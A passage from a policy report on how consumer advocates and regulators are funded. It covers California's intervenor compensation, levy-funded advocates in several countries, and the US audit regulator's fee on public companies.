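| Excessive or inefficient hours | $230,000 |
| Clerical work, meals, routine travel and other excluded items | $137,000 |
| No substantial contribution | $131,000 |
| Other | $51,000 |

The CPUC can also cut a claim for duplicated work. Each group must explain how it coordinated with the CPUC's in-house ratepayer advocate and with other intervenors, for example by sharing an expert witness. The CPUC has refused to pay for two lawyers from the same group who worked on the same document.

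Hourly rates may not exceed the market rate for people with similar training and experience. In 2012 a lawyer with three or four years' experience could ask for $205 to $240 an hour, and an expert with the same experience for $130 to $190. The CPUC admitted that the 2005 study behind these rates was inadequate and introduced new ranges in 2021 after another study.

The auditor concluded that the CPUC had generally followed the law and reviewed claims thoroughly, but found some lax administration. The CPUC had no formal procedure for checking qualifications. The former director of the Utility Consumers' Action Network (UCAN), a San Diego group, had claimed compensation as a lawyer while he was not an active member of the state bar. The CPUC also calculated the interest on one award as $22,100 when it should have been $560.

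The utility involved usually pays the award, and the CPUC must then adjust rates so that the utility recovers the money. If a case concerns a whole class of utilities, the CPUC pays from a fee on customers' bills across the state. Shareholders therefore don't normally bear the cost. Customers also pay for the utility's own lawyers and experts, as far as the CPUC allows those costs in rates. From 2008 to 2012 intervenors received $25.5 million, or about 13 cents a year for each Californian.

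### Who receives the money

The CPUC decided 337 claims in those five years. It paid 62 in full, rejected six entirely and reduced the other 269, awarding 84% of the money requested. Ten groups received 84% of the total, and TURN alone received half:

| Group | Awarded, 2008–2012 | Share of request | Share of group's revenue in one recent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TURN | $12.7 million | 94% | 89% |
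| UCAN | $3.0 million | 87% | 24% |
| Disability Rights Advocates | $1.3 million | 83% | 2% |
| Aglet Consumer Alliance | $910,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Greenlining Institute | $729,000 | 49% | 2% |
| Center for Biological Diversity | $726,000 | 87% | Under 1% |
| Consumer Federation of California | $637,000 | 77% | 25% |
| Green Power Institute | $502,000 | 91% | 100% |
| Rancho Peñasquitos Concerned Citizens | $461,000 | 97% | 100% |
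| Natural Resources Defense Council | $392,000 | 80% | Under 1% |
| All others | $4.1 million | 67% | – |

The ten together received between $3.1 million and $3.6 million in every year except 2009, when three large cases helped raise the total to $7.8 million.

TURN was the leading recipient from the start. The mid-1980s Los Angeles Times article *Involvement Pays for Consumer Groups* reported that TURN had won more than $400,000 in the first two years of awards. From 2020 to early 2024, it requested $26.4 million and received $24.8 million, according to an Orange County Register article that TURN reproduces on its website. Its average annual awards in that period were more than twice those of a decade earlier. TURN's 12 lawyers and five analysts work on about 100 cases in a typical year.

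Concentration isn't necessarily wasteful, because rate cases are long and technical, and a permanent staff can build on what it learned in the last one. The 15 cases behind the auditor's sample also drew a wide range of groups, from disability advocates to residents protecting a single road in the town of Ramona. But people interviewed by Westbrook and colleagues said customers close to losing their electricity often went unrepresented, even in states that pay intervenors.

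Most of TURN's revenue depends on the regulator whose proposals it criticises, which is another risk. Nothing in the audit suggests that TURN has softened its positions as a result. Groups can ask the CPUC for a rehearing and then go to court, but only over legal errors. In 2012 nine groups asked the CPUC to explain the standards it used to judge whether hours were reasonable. The programme's coordinator kept the subject off the agenda of a workshop the following month and suggested that they file a petition.

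### How long payment takes

The law gives the CPUC 75 days to decide a claim. From 2008 to 2012 it met that deadline for 20 of 336 claims (6%) and was more than six months late on 101. CPUC officials blamed heavy caseloads and newer deadlines that took priority, but they had never studied where the delays arose. The State Auditor recommended that they do so and was still pursuing the recommendation in its follow-up, *Report 2012-118 Recommendations and Responses in 2014-041*.

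More recent delays are visible in the CPUC's own running list of undecided claims, *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026). Three versions from 2026 give these counts:

| Date of list | Undecided claims | More than 75 days old | More than a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 104 | 78 | 21 |
| 1 June | 141 | 111 | 32 |
| 24 August | 137 | 105 | 41 |

On 1 June, CPUC staff still had two requests from December 2024, one from UCAN for $122,333 and one from the Green Power Institute for $403,164. The oldest undecided claim dated from January 2023. Undecided claims on the CPUC's August list totaled more than $20 million.

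A list of undecided claims overstates the usual wait because claims decided quickly soon drop off it. Following the same claims over time partly avoids this problem. Of the 104 claims on the CPUC's January list, 55 were still there in August, so each had waited at least seven months.

Some groups fared much better than others. TURN had 19 claims of its own on the January list, and 17 had gone by August. The Green Power Institute, the renewable-energy arm of the research organisation the Pacific Institute, had 17 claims on the January list, and all were still there in August. The CPUC had scheduled 13 of them for its meeting on 3 September, along with two claims from other groups that were barely two months old. The lists don't include reasons for the delays, and the Green Power Institute's claims may have been harder to assess. The Green Power Institute is an experienced claimant, so long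 delays don't affect only newcomers.

### Why slow payment favours established groups

One organisation that often appears before the CPUC told Westbrook and colleagues that it waits about 30 months on average between the opening of a case and payment, so a lawyer it hires today may bring in no money for that long. This is one organisation's estimate, and the study's main sponsor, the Environmental Defense Fund, had eight undecided claims of its own in August 2026. But the estimate is consistent with the CPUC's lists, which measure only the wait after a group files its claim.

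Groups without savings have to borrow, and interviewees reported interest rates of 9% to 10%. A group that borrowed $100,000 for 30 months at 9.5% simple interest would owe $23,750 in interest. The CPUC adds interest to late awards, but only from the 75th day after the claim and at a much lower rate. A group could therefore receive its full claim and still lose money. One intervenor took its banker to meet a commissioner to show the strain late payment caused.

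An established group can pay this year's staff with awards from earlier cases, and it can absorb a rejection because it has dozens of other claims. A group with a single case has to find all the money in advance and may get none back. One community group told the auditor that it could take part only because its lawyer agreed to work without a promise of payment. The Center for Biological Diversity financed part of its work on the Sunrise Powerlink with two loans that it had to repay out of any award. A well-known national organisation can probably find such a lender more easily than a neighbourhood group can.

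Experience also helps with claiming compensation. The ten largest recipients got 88% of what they requested, and everyone else got 67%. Repeat intervenors know which tasks the CPUC excludes and how to divide their hours by issue. They may also do better work, and the auditor's figures can't separate the two explanations.

All this weakens the threat of replacement by a rival, the safeguard that Ayres and Braithwaite relied on. A challenger to TURN would need enough working capital to operate for perhaps two and a half years before its first payment arrived.

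More than half of the 13 active state programmes pay sooner than California's, approving a budget in advance and reimbursing costs as they arise. Michigan reimburses up to 85% of a grant this way, and an independent board releases the rest after approving a final report. Maine used to calculate compensation at the end of a case, and nobody applied. In 2024 it began offering money earlier, but by May 2026 only one group had asked for any. Earlier payment removes one obstacle, but a group must still know about the programme and find a lawyer who understands utility cases.

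### Insurance rates under Proposition 103

Proposition 103 requires insurers to get approval from California's elected insurance commissioner before changing rates for home, car and most other property and liability cover. Anyone may challenge a proposed rate. A challenger who represents consumers and makes a substantial contribution to the decision can recover reasonable fees from the insurer. Unlike the CPUC's programme, this one has no financial hardship test.

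Insurance intervenor fees are even more concentrated. Consumer Watchdog, a Santa Monica group whose founder wrote the proposition, received $1,427,280.80 in 2025, or 96.78% of the total, according to Araullo's *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*. The only other recipient, the education foundation of the Consumer Federation of California, received $47,500. Consumer Watchdog had received $643,530 in 2024, and insurers put its total since 2013 at more than $11.2 million.

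Insurers argue that the programme pays one organisation to slow down rate decisions. The Answer San Diego's *'Rewarding delay:' CA insurance 'intervenor' collected big fees in '25* quotes Nicole Mahrt-Ganley, a spokesperson for an insurers' association, who accused the organisation of having a "monopoly on this cash cow". The complaint became stronger as insurers withdrew from wildfire-prone areas, because a company that can't raise its rates quickly has more reason to leave.

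Consumer Watchdog replied, according to Insurance Journal, that the 2025 payments covered work going back to 2021 and included fees from 14 challenges that the commissioner, Ricardo Lara, had held up until May. If so, the doubling of its income in 2025 is weak evidence of how active the group was that year. The group also attributed the lack of other intervenors to the difficulty of getting paid. The group and the insurers each offer an explanation that suits their own interests, but the CPUC's record suggests that slow payment does discourage small groups.

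In 2025 Lara proposed rule changes that would have clarified what counts as a substantial contribution and required public reports on intervenors' work and fees. Judges would have had to meet timetables and publish an update on each pending case every 30 days. Several of these measures could have helped new groups, which need to know what the standard is and when a decision will come. But Consumer Watchdog said the plan would "derail the public participation process". It had reason to worry about who would apply a new definition of substantial contribution, because the commissioner whose decisions it attacks also decides its fees.

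Consumer Watchdog (2026) announced on 4 June that Lara had withdrawn the proposal. On 29 October the group then attacked new regulations from his department that create an alternative process for reviewing and approving rates. Balber (2026), in *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates*, argued for the group that the regulations would shut out the public and, had they applied earlier, would have blocked $2.6 billion in savings on car, home and liability insurance. If insurers can choose a process with little room for challenge, the right to compensation will be worth much less, even though the law that grants it stays the same.

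### Whether intervention changes decisions

Supporters of both programmes point to savings many times larger than the fees. In one rate case, the CPUC estimated that an intervenor had saved customers $354 million, and awarded it $784,000. In another, it credited an intervenor with about $130 million in savings and awarded it $586,000. TURN says it saved Californians hundreds of millions of dollars between 2020 and early 2024.

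These figures show that the groups argued for lower rates and that the CPUC often agreed with them at least in part, but not what would have happened without the groups. The CPUC's in-house advocate had 137 authorised positions in 2012 and took part in 176 proceedings that year, so it might have made many of the same arguments. A utility that expects opposition may also ask for more than it needs, in which case a cut to its request overstates the saving. Some savings may also be temporary. One of TURN's listed successes was stopping San Diego Gas & Electric from collecting $514 million for wildfire prevention before the CPUC had reviewed the spending, but the CPUC could still allow some of it after the review.

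Michigan publishes more detail, and its figures show how hard it is to assign credit. The board that awards its grants estimates the savings from each one. For grants that closed in 2024, it listed the same $124 million from a Consumers Energy rate case beside both the Michigan Environmental Council's grant and the Citizens Utility Board's. It did the same with $19.6 million from a DTE Electric case. The listed savings add up to about $598 million, of which about $145 million is double counting. In the DTE case, the utility had asked to raise residential rates by 13.9% and got 6.38%. Both groups contributed to that result, but the state's attorney general also receives money from the same fund to represent consumers.

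The compensation decisions are slightly better evidence, because the CPUC has to identify what each group contributed. But in the auditor's 20 cases, it removed only about 2% of the money requested for lack of a substantial contribution, so the decisions are still weak evidence of which work mattered. In the AT&T case, the judges thought the CPUC had not made the connection at all.

No published study appears to have compared California cases that had paid intervenors with similar cases that had none. A simple comparison would mislead because experienced groups choose the large, contested cases in which a utility's request is most vulnerable. A state that can't fund every eligible applicant could choose among them by lottery, then compare the final rates in cases with and without funded applicants. Michigan's grant fund regularly reaches its limit of $2.1 million a year, so a trial might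 be feasible there.

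## Consumer advocates funded by levies on energy and telecommunications firms

A standing consumer advocate is a permanent body with a regular budget and a legal mandate to represent consumers before regulators. The money usually comes from an industry levy, which firms pass on to their customers. Unlike intervenors paid claim by claim, the advocate doesn't have to wait for a case to end to pay its staff. But a legislature or a minister normally has to approve its budget.

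### State advocates in the United States

Maryland set up an Office of People's Counsel in 1924, but most states created their advocates in the 1970s and early 1980s, when inflation and rising fuel costs led utilities to ask for repeated rate increases. More than 40 states now have an advocate. The advocate joins a rate case as a formal party, so its lawyers can demand documents from the utility and question the utility's witnesses, and they can usually challenge the regulator's decision in court.

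Pennsylvania's Office of Consumer Advocate, created in 1976, is typical. The state's utility commission bills each utility for a share of the office's budget, and the utilities recover the charge through their rates. The law caps the total at 0.05% of the utilities' revenue in the state, so a household that spends $2,000 a year on utility bills contributes at most about $1. The attorney general appoints the advocate with the state senate's consent, and the legislature approves the budget.

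Ohio also charges its utilities for the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel. The attorney general appoints its nine-member board, with three members each representing residential consumers, organised labour and family farmers. In 2011 the legislature cut the office's budget by about half and ended its call centre for consumers. Taxpayers saved almost nothing, because the money had come from utilities. The levy meant the office didn't have to compete with schools and roads for tax money, but legislators who wanted it to do less could still cut its budget.

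### Whether advocates lower rates

When a regulator sets rates, it decides how much profit a utility may earn on the money its shareholders have invested. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared these allowed returns across US states and over time in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* (2014), and found that regulators allowed lower returns where a state had a consumer advocate. For a utility with $4 billion of shareholders' money, even a quarter of a percentage point is worth $10 million a year, which is more than most advocates have to spend.

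This is better evidence than intervenors' self-reported savings because it compares cases with an advocate to cases without one. But states did not adopt advocates at random. A state whose voters were angry about electricity prices was more likely both to create an advocate and to have politicians who appointed tough regulators. Following the same state over time controls for its permanent characteristics, but not for a change in political mood that led to both the advocate and the lower returns.

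Utilities also choose when to ask for a rate increase, which could bias the comparison the other way. A utility that expects an advocate to attack a weak request may not file it. The cases that remain would be the strongest, and the advocate's effect would look smaller than it was.

Florida's Office of Public Counsel, created in 1974, belongs to the state legislature, which appoints its head. It often negotiates a settlement directly with a utility and then asks the state's Public Service Commission to approve it. In *Stipulated settlements, the consumer advocate and utility regulation in Florida* (2009), Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, examined reviews of telephone, electricity and gas companies' earnings from 1976 to 2002. Settlements involving the office accounted for just under a third of the reviews but more than three-quarters of the rate reductions, and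 were worth nearly $4 billion to customers.

In return, the utilities got benefits such as more freedom over how they accounted for their costs. In 1999 Florida Power & Light agreed to cut its rates by $350 million a year for three years. If its revenue rose above an agreed threshold, customers would get two-thirds of the excess, up to a limit, and shareholders would keep the rest. The company could therefore benefit from growth without facing another rate case as soon as its profits rose.

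Selection could explain much of the difference between settled and unsettled cases. A utility earning more than its allowed return has good reason to settle, because it expects the regulator to cut its rates anyway. Interest rates also fell during much of the period, which lowered utilities' costs. The commission might have ordered many of the same reductions after a full hearing. Littlechild's stronger evidence is the content of the agreements, which included multi-year revenue-sharing deals unlike what the commission usually ordered.

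An advocate's bargaining power also depends on whether the regulator will approve a settlement the advocate has not joined. In 2025 Florida Power & Light settled a rate case with a group of mostly large business customers, and the commission approved the agreement over the Office of Public Counsel's opposition.

### Energy Consumers Australia

Australia's energy ministers founded Energy Consumers Australia (ECA) in 2015 to represent households and small businesses. The Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the main wholesale electricity and gas markets, collects a levy from energy companies through its fees and passes it to ECA. In the year to June 2025, the levy supplied A$10.3 million of ECA's A$10.9 million income, according to ECA's *Annual Report 2025*. The levy came to about A$0.77 for each of the 13.4 million households and small businesses ECA represents.

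Ministers have more control over ECA than energy companies do. The federal, state and territory energy ministers appoint its board and approve its budget. ECA is a non-profit company whose only member is South Australia's energy minister, acting on behalf of the others.

ECA has no general power to make companies hand over information, and it cannot ask a tribunal to reconsider the merits of a decision on network prices. Consumer groups used to have a limited right to do so. Network companies could also appeal, and an appeal right open to everyone tends to favour those who can afford the most appeals. The federal parliament abolished the procedure in 2017, mainly because network companies had used it to win higher prices.

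ECA's main formal tool is proposing changes to the energy market's rules, which anyone can do. In the 2024–25 financial year it proposed four rule changes for gas networks. As households switch from gas to electricity, fewer customers remain to pay for the pipes. Network owners have responded by asking to recover their investment sooner through accelerated depreciation, which ECA says adds A$100 to A$200 to bills. The body that writes the rules began consulting on the first proposal in June 2025. A group that relies on compensation after a case has little reason to do this kind of work, because it may never lead to a case.

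Energy Consumers Australia (ECA) also took part in existing cases. In February 2025 it commissioned modelling to argue against accelerated depreciation for Jemena, which owns gas pipes in New South Wales. The regulator's final decision in May reduced the extra cost to customers but did not remove it. ECA counts this as a success, though the regulator's own staff also worked on the question and other groups could comment.

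### ACCAN

The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) does similar work for telephone and internet customers, with much less money. Section 593 of Australia's Telecommunications Act lets the communications minister make grants to consumer bodies. The government recovers the cost from telecommunications carriers through an annual licence charge. The charge is based partly on the minister's estimate of the year's grants, according to the Federal Register of Legislation (2026).

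The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Funding of telecommunications consumer representation grants* (2025) reports that ACCAN received A$2.721 million this way in 2024–25. ACCAN's member organisations (102 that year) elect its board, so ministers have less say over who runs it than they do at ECA, but closer control over its money. The department paid the grant in five instalments, each after checking ACCAN's work against six performance indicators. Over the year, ACCAN made 62 policy submissions and gave 172 interviews or comments to the media.

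Like ECA, ACCAN relies mainly on persuasion. The grant did not cover all the specialised work that regulation requires. According to ACCAN's *Economic Regulation Quarterly Progress Report*, the minister signed a separate grant in November 2024 so that ACCAN could take part in decisions about NBN Co, the government-owned company that runs the national broadband network. The government owned the company under review and also decided whether ACCAN would have the money to take part.

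### Britain's energy advocate

Britain has replaced its energy advocate twice since 2000. A law passed that year created energywatch, a public body that handled complaints and represented gas and electricity customers. In 2008 the government merged it with the postal watchdog and an older consumer council to form Consumer Focus. In 2010 a new coalition government announced that it would abolish Consumer Focus as part of a wider reduction in the number of public bodies. In April 2012 the government said that Citizens Advice, a charity best known for its local advice offices, would take over the general advocacy work, according to Citizens Advice's *Social policy impact report 2011/12*. The energy and postal staff, by then called Consumer Futures, moved to the charity in April 2014.

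Energy companies pay licence fees to the regulator, Ofgem, which passes part of the money to the Department for Business and Trade. The department uses it to fund Citizens Advice and other bodies, including a unit that helps vulnerable customers at risk of disconnection. A separate levy on postal companies funds work on postal services. A minister told Parliament in June 2026 that the government approves the energy levy every year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Energy*.

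Citizens Advice received £8.3 million in levy money for consumer advocacy in the year to March 2025, according to its *85 years of the people's champion* (2025). That was about 5% of the charity's £167.8 million income. The charity had estimated that year's energy advocacy budget at about 11p per household.

Citizens Advice has stronger legal powers than either Australian body. It can require Ofgem and energy companies to supply information it needs. It can also appeal to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews Ofgem's decisions on company licences, or join a company's appeal. When Northern Powergrid, which runs electricity networks in northern England, appealed for an extra £157 million from customers, Citizens Advice intervened against it. The company got £42 million, according to Citizens Advice's *Draft Consumer Work Plan 2024/25*. Ofgem also defended its decision in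 the appeal, so the £115 million difference doesn't measure what the charity achieved. Citizens Advice's *Our Energy consultation responses* lists its April 2026 application to intervene in a new appeal over network prices.

Citizens Advice's work on the price cap, Ofgem's limit on what suppliers can charge most households, is easier to assess. The charity noticed that Ofgem was setting the cap for all customers using some data that applied only to those without prepayment meters, and Ofgem changed its method. The charity itself estimates that its interventions lowered the cap by about £2.50 per household, compared with a cost of about 8p per household for its energy advocacy in 2023–24. Someone else might have found the error later, but because the charity identified a specific mistake that Ofgem then corrected, the link between the work and the result is much clearer than in a rate case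 with many parties.

### Reorganisations and budgets

The abolition of Consumer Focus is a warning about relying on a levy for independence. Energy and postal companies paid for its work on their industries, so abolishing it could save taxpayers little on that work. It had also been effective, helping to win a refund of more than £60 million in 2010 for gas customers of the supplier npower. The government presented the decision as a way to reduce the number of public bodies, and there is no good evidence that it was retaliating for anything Consumer Focus had said. Even an advocate that has not offended a minister can be abolished in a general reorganisation.

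The levy outlasted the bodies it paid for. Each time one closed, the government redirected the levy to a successor, which kept the work going but gave the people doing it little security. In 2021, 13 years after energywatch closed, Ofgem's *Licence fee principles* proposed removing references to it from the list of costs that licence fees cover.

Moving the advocacy role from Consumer Focus to Citizens Advice, a charity, also reduced ministers' control over it. Ministers appointed the chair of Consumer Focus, but Citizens Advice chooses its own trustees, and ministers can't simply abolish it. They can still approve a smaller levy or ask Parliament to give the role to another body.

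None of the three advocates outside the United States suffered a cut in its latest full set of comparable figures:

| Advocate | Levy money, 2023–24 | Levy money, 2024–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECA | A$9.28 million | A$10.31 million | +11% |
| ACCAN | A$2.62 million | A$2.72 million | +4% |
| Citizens Advice | £6.46 million | £8.27 million | +28% |

The British increase of £1.81 million was almost exactly what Citizens Advice had requested in its draft plan. Nearly half of the request was to prepare for a new role representing customers of heat networks, which pipe heat from a central source to several buildings. Energy companies' total payments have since risen further. Ofgem's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists a transfer of £33.7 million to the business department for advocacy services, up from £17.9 million a year earlier. That money supports several organisations,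 so the rise does not mean that Citizens Advice's own advocacy budget nearly doubled.

Reviews can still change an advocate's position without cutting its budget. ECA's constitution requires an independent review every five years, and the consulting firm Deloitte carried one out in 2025. A fixed schedule is safer than letting a minister order a review after an unwelcome report, although ministers decide what to do with the findings. In Britain, the Independent Water Commission recommended in July 2025 that Citizens Advice also take over consumer advocacy in the water industry. The existing consumer body would become an ombudsman that settles individual complaints.

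Telecommunications customers in Britain still have no equivalent advocate. The UK culture department (DCMS) proposed one in *Telecoms Consumer Advocacy* (2019), but Citizens Advice later complained of no real progress. A part-time expert panel advises the regulator instead. In September 2026 Citizens Advice published a paper, listed in its *Our Energy research*, arguing that its own statutory role should be expanded. The charity may be right that the panel is too weak, but it would also gain money and influence from the change.

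### Expertise and caution

A permanent advocate can attend the meetings that set technical rules, long before anyone files a case. Citizens Advice expected to sit on dozens of panels and working groups in 2024–25, including some that oversee how companies share the costs of balancing electricity supply and demand. Much of this work is dull, and a small group would struggle to find a volunteer for it. But a technical rule can move large sums between companies and customers, as happened with the price cap error.

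Citizens Advice also has the advantage that people bring their problems to its advisers. Its *Consumer Work Plan 2026/7* calls the link between this advice and its advocacy the charity's "super power". The charity can notice a new problem while the regulator is still relying on reports from companies.

During 2022, Citizens Advice gave Ofgem evidence that suppliers were forcing prepayment meters on people who could not afford to top them up. The charity's *Essential services, Essential oversight* says that Ofgem took no meaningful action until Citizens Advice published its findings and The Times ran an undercover investigation. This is the charity's account of its own success, but its public criticism is on record and counts against the idea that levy funding makes an advocate timid.

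However, ministers decide the charity's budget, not Ofgem, so a harder test is whether an advocate will attack ministers. Government grants of all kinds, including the levy money, came to £101.7 million in 2024–25, about 61% of Citizens Advice's income. Ministers approve its core grant of £28.3 million only one year at a time. A minister who disliked its energy campaigns could threaten to cut far more than the £8.3 million for advocacy. No such threat is known, but if a charity softened a report to avoid one, there would be little evidence of it.

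Voluntary gifts from energy companies also create a tie to them that the levy was meant to avoid. Citizens Advice lists British Gas, E.ON Next, OVO Energy and So Energy among its funders, and some energy companies pay for advice and education programmes. ECA runs a scholarship in partnership with SA Power Networks, which owns electricity lines in South Australia. These sums may be small and may help people, but a company can choose to stop paying them, which it can't do with a levy.

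### Crowding out

A single official advocate can also leave less room for others. ACCAN has been the only body to receive section 593 funding since 2009, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Consumer representation*. Earlier grants went to several smaller groups. A larger organisation can keep specialists on staff, but a consumer group that disagrees with ACCAN now has to find money elsewhere. Officials may also feel that hearing from ACCAN is enough consultation with consumers.

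Consumers often want different things. Electricity tariffs that vary with the time of day or with peak use can save money for a family with a battery or an electric car that can charge overnight, but a renter in a poorly insulated flat may be unable to avoid the expensive hours. ECA has opposed moving every household onto these tariffs. It would keep them for people who benefit and protect those who don't, which seems reasonable, but a group representing only battery owners, or only renters, would probably ask for something else.

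Both Australian bodies give some of their money to other groups. ECA spent A$2.26 million on grants in 2024–25, or 22% of its expenses, and has simplified its application process to attract smaller organisations. ACCAN committed about A$55,000 to two new projects and paid about A$103,000 towards three older ones, mostly for research.

Funding other groups through ECA widens participation, but it is a weak substitute for the competition that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. A group that hoped to replace ECA would have to ask ECA's board for its grant. The board also has to draw its directors from a small field. One director manages policy and research for the St Vincent de Paul Society in Victoria, and ECA supports the society's long-running study of energy tariffs. Directors can stand aside from particular decisions, but this doesn't help a group that no director knows.

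### Canada's mixed model

Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC, can order companies to pay the costs of groups that take part in its proceedings, so the money doesn't go to one permanent advocate. To qualify, a group has to represent customers with an interest in the outcome, participate responsibly, and help the CRTC understand the issues better. It doesn't have to win any of its arguments. The CRTC generally divides the costs among the companies involved according to their telecommunications revenue. For example, three companies with revenues in the ratio 5:3:2 would pay C$25,000, C$15,000 and C$10,000 of a C$50,000 award.

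This lets rival groups claim for work in the same case, even when they disagree. But like California's programme, it pays only after the work is done, which favours experienced claimants such as the Public Interest Advocacy Centre in Ottawa.

The CRTC had no similar power to award costs in broadcasting cases, so it used money from broadcasting takeovers. Companies that bought broadcasters had to spend part of the purchase price on benefits to the public. When the telephone company BCE bought the television network CTV in 2011, C$3 million of this money went to create the Broadcasting Participation Fund. BCE's purchase of another broadcaster, Astral, in 2013 added C$2 million. The fund is an independent non-profit, and its board decides which public-interest groups to reimburse for work in CRTC broadcasting proceedings.

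BCE therefore paid for participants without choosing them, and the CRTC didn't have to judge the claims of its own critics. Several groups could draw on the fund, so no single group became the official voice of the public. But the fund depended on large mergers, which happen less regularly than broadcasting disputes, so it could run short just when a major policy review began. The Online Streaming Act of 2023 addressed this by letting the CRTC require broadcasters and streaming services to fund public-interest participation. The CRTC still has to decide how much to require, and from whom.

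## The US audit regulator and its fee on public companies, 2002 to 2026

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a regulator, rather than an advocate, funded by a levy. It writes rules for the accounting firms that audit US public companies, inspects their work, and can fine them or bar them from auditing these companies. Most of its money comes from the audited companies, not the accounting firms it inspects. Some plans for overseeing AI developers use the PCAOB as a model.

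### A profession that paid for its own oversight

A public company publishes accounts every year and hires an outside accounting firm to check them. Investors rely on the audit, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, in accounts that Andersen had approved. Enron went bankrupt the next month.

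Andersen employees had destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had lost its clients long before. The $52 million gave the firm an obvious reason to keep Enron happy. It is harder to say how much of the failure came from that and how much from bad judgement.

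Andersen's overseers also depended on the profession's money. In 1977 the accountants' professional association, the AICPA, set up the Public Oversight Board, which accounting firms financed through their dues. Under the board's supervision, large firms reviewed each other's work every three years. Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a clean review weeks after Enron's bankruptcy. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wanted the board to check whether firms were obeying the rules on financial ties to their clients. The profession's representatives replied that they would not pay for the work. The board's members voted to dissolve it in January 2002.

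That June another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, revealed that it had wrongly accounted for $3.8 billion of expenses. A month later Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. The SEC appoints the board's five members for five-year terms.

### How the fee works

Section 109 of the Act, reproduced in Justia's *§7219. Funding* (2021), sets out the funding. Each year the board draws up a budget, which the SEC has to approve. The board subtracts the registration and annual fees that accounting firms pay it, and recovers the rest through the accounting support fee. The SEC approves this fee too, and it can't exceed the expenses the board may recover. Since 2010 broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, have paid a share based on their capital. Everything else comes from public companies, in proportion to their value on the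 stock market:

company's fee = total charged to companies × (company's average market value ÷ combined average market value of all assessed companies)

The total charged to companies in 2026 is $280.3 million, according to *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026). A company with 0.1% of the assessed market value therefore pays about $280,300, and one with 2% pays about $5.6 million. If the assessed companies were worth a total of $70 trillion, a company worth $1 billion would pay about $4,000. A rise in a company's share price increases its bill only if its market value has grown faster than the rest of the market.

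Ordinary companies with an average market value below $75 million pay no fee, nor do investment funds below $500 million, according to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The formula counts only a tenth of a fund's value, so a $10 billion fund pays as much as a $1 billion company. The largest companies pay most of the total. When the board sent early bills to more than 8,500 companies, the top 1,000 owed 87% of the money and just under two-thirds of companies owed $1,000 or less, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes Oxley hit*.

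Companies must pay the fee within 30 days, and late payers owe interest at 6% a year. The more serious penalty is that, with a few exceptions, an accounting firm may not sign a clean audit opinion for a company whose fee is overdue. A public company needs that opinion to file its annual accounts, so the board can collect from thousands of companies without suing many of them.

### Separating the payer from the inspected firm

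According to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, the board's largest source of funding is the companies whose accounts registered firms must audit. An accounting firm that resents an inspection therefore can't retaliate by withholding the money, as the profession did in 2000. A company can't reduce its bill by hiring a lenient auditor, because the fee doesn't depend on who the auditor is or what inspectors have found.

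The Act also bars the board from funding its own work with the fines it imposes. The board can fine an accounting firm up to $15 million, but the money goes towards scholarships for accounting students, and only once Congress has authorised the spending. An overseer that kept its fines would have a financial reason to find violations, a bias in the opposite direction from capture.

But the companies that pay the fee have their own interest in how strict inspections are. Their shareholders gain from honest accounts, but their managers may prefer a cheap and easy audit, and tougher inspections can make audits more expensive. Olson's theory of collective action suggests that the fee alone will seldom provoke organised resistance, because it is spread across thousands of companies. The few large accounting firms that are inspected every year have much more at stake, and they can lobby the SEC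 or Congress even though they pay little of the fee.

The Act created an independently funded inspector of accounting firms but did not change who pays for the audits themselves. Each company still hires and pays its own accounting firm, although experiments with other kinds of auditor suggest that this arrangement can distort what those auditors report.

### What inspectors find

The board must annually inspect any firm that audits more than 100 public companies, and must inspect other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. The board publishes the serious deficiencies it finds in those audits. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's overall quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives the firm a reason to fix them but leaves investors uninformed in the meantime.

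A deficiency usually means that the auditor did too little work to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be right. In a statement on the board's budget, SEC commissioner Jaime Lizarraga (2023) gave deficiency rates of 29% for 2020 and 34% for 2021, and expected 40% for 2022. The board later reported rates of 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024.

Lizarraga took the rising rate as a reason to fund strong inspections. Another commissioner, Hester Peirce (2023), cited the 40% figure in *Twenty Years, Forty %?* as troubling evidence about how well the board was doing its job after two decades. The rates can't settle the disagreement, because they would rise if audits got worse, but also if inspectors got stricter or better at choosing which audits to examine.

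The board deliberately picks many risky audits to inspect, so its deficiency rate also overstates how common bad audits are. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 audits are risky and half of those are deficient, while only a tenth of the other 900 are. The true rate is 14%, but inspectors who examine 80 risky audits and 20 others will find a rate of 42%.

### Whether inspections improve audits

Auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States must register with the board, but some countries refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and they reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs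 of manipulated earnings. Lamoreaux found no such differences before the board began inspections, which makes it less likely that the auditors in countries that allowed inspection were already better.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, compares companies that came under oversight at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. After oversight began, share prices responded more strongly to earnings news, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The result doesn't show directly that audits improved, since the mere existence of inspectors might have reassured investors.

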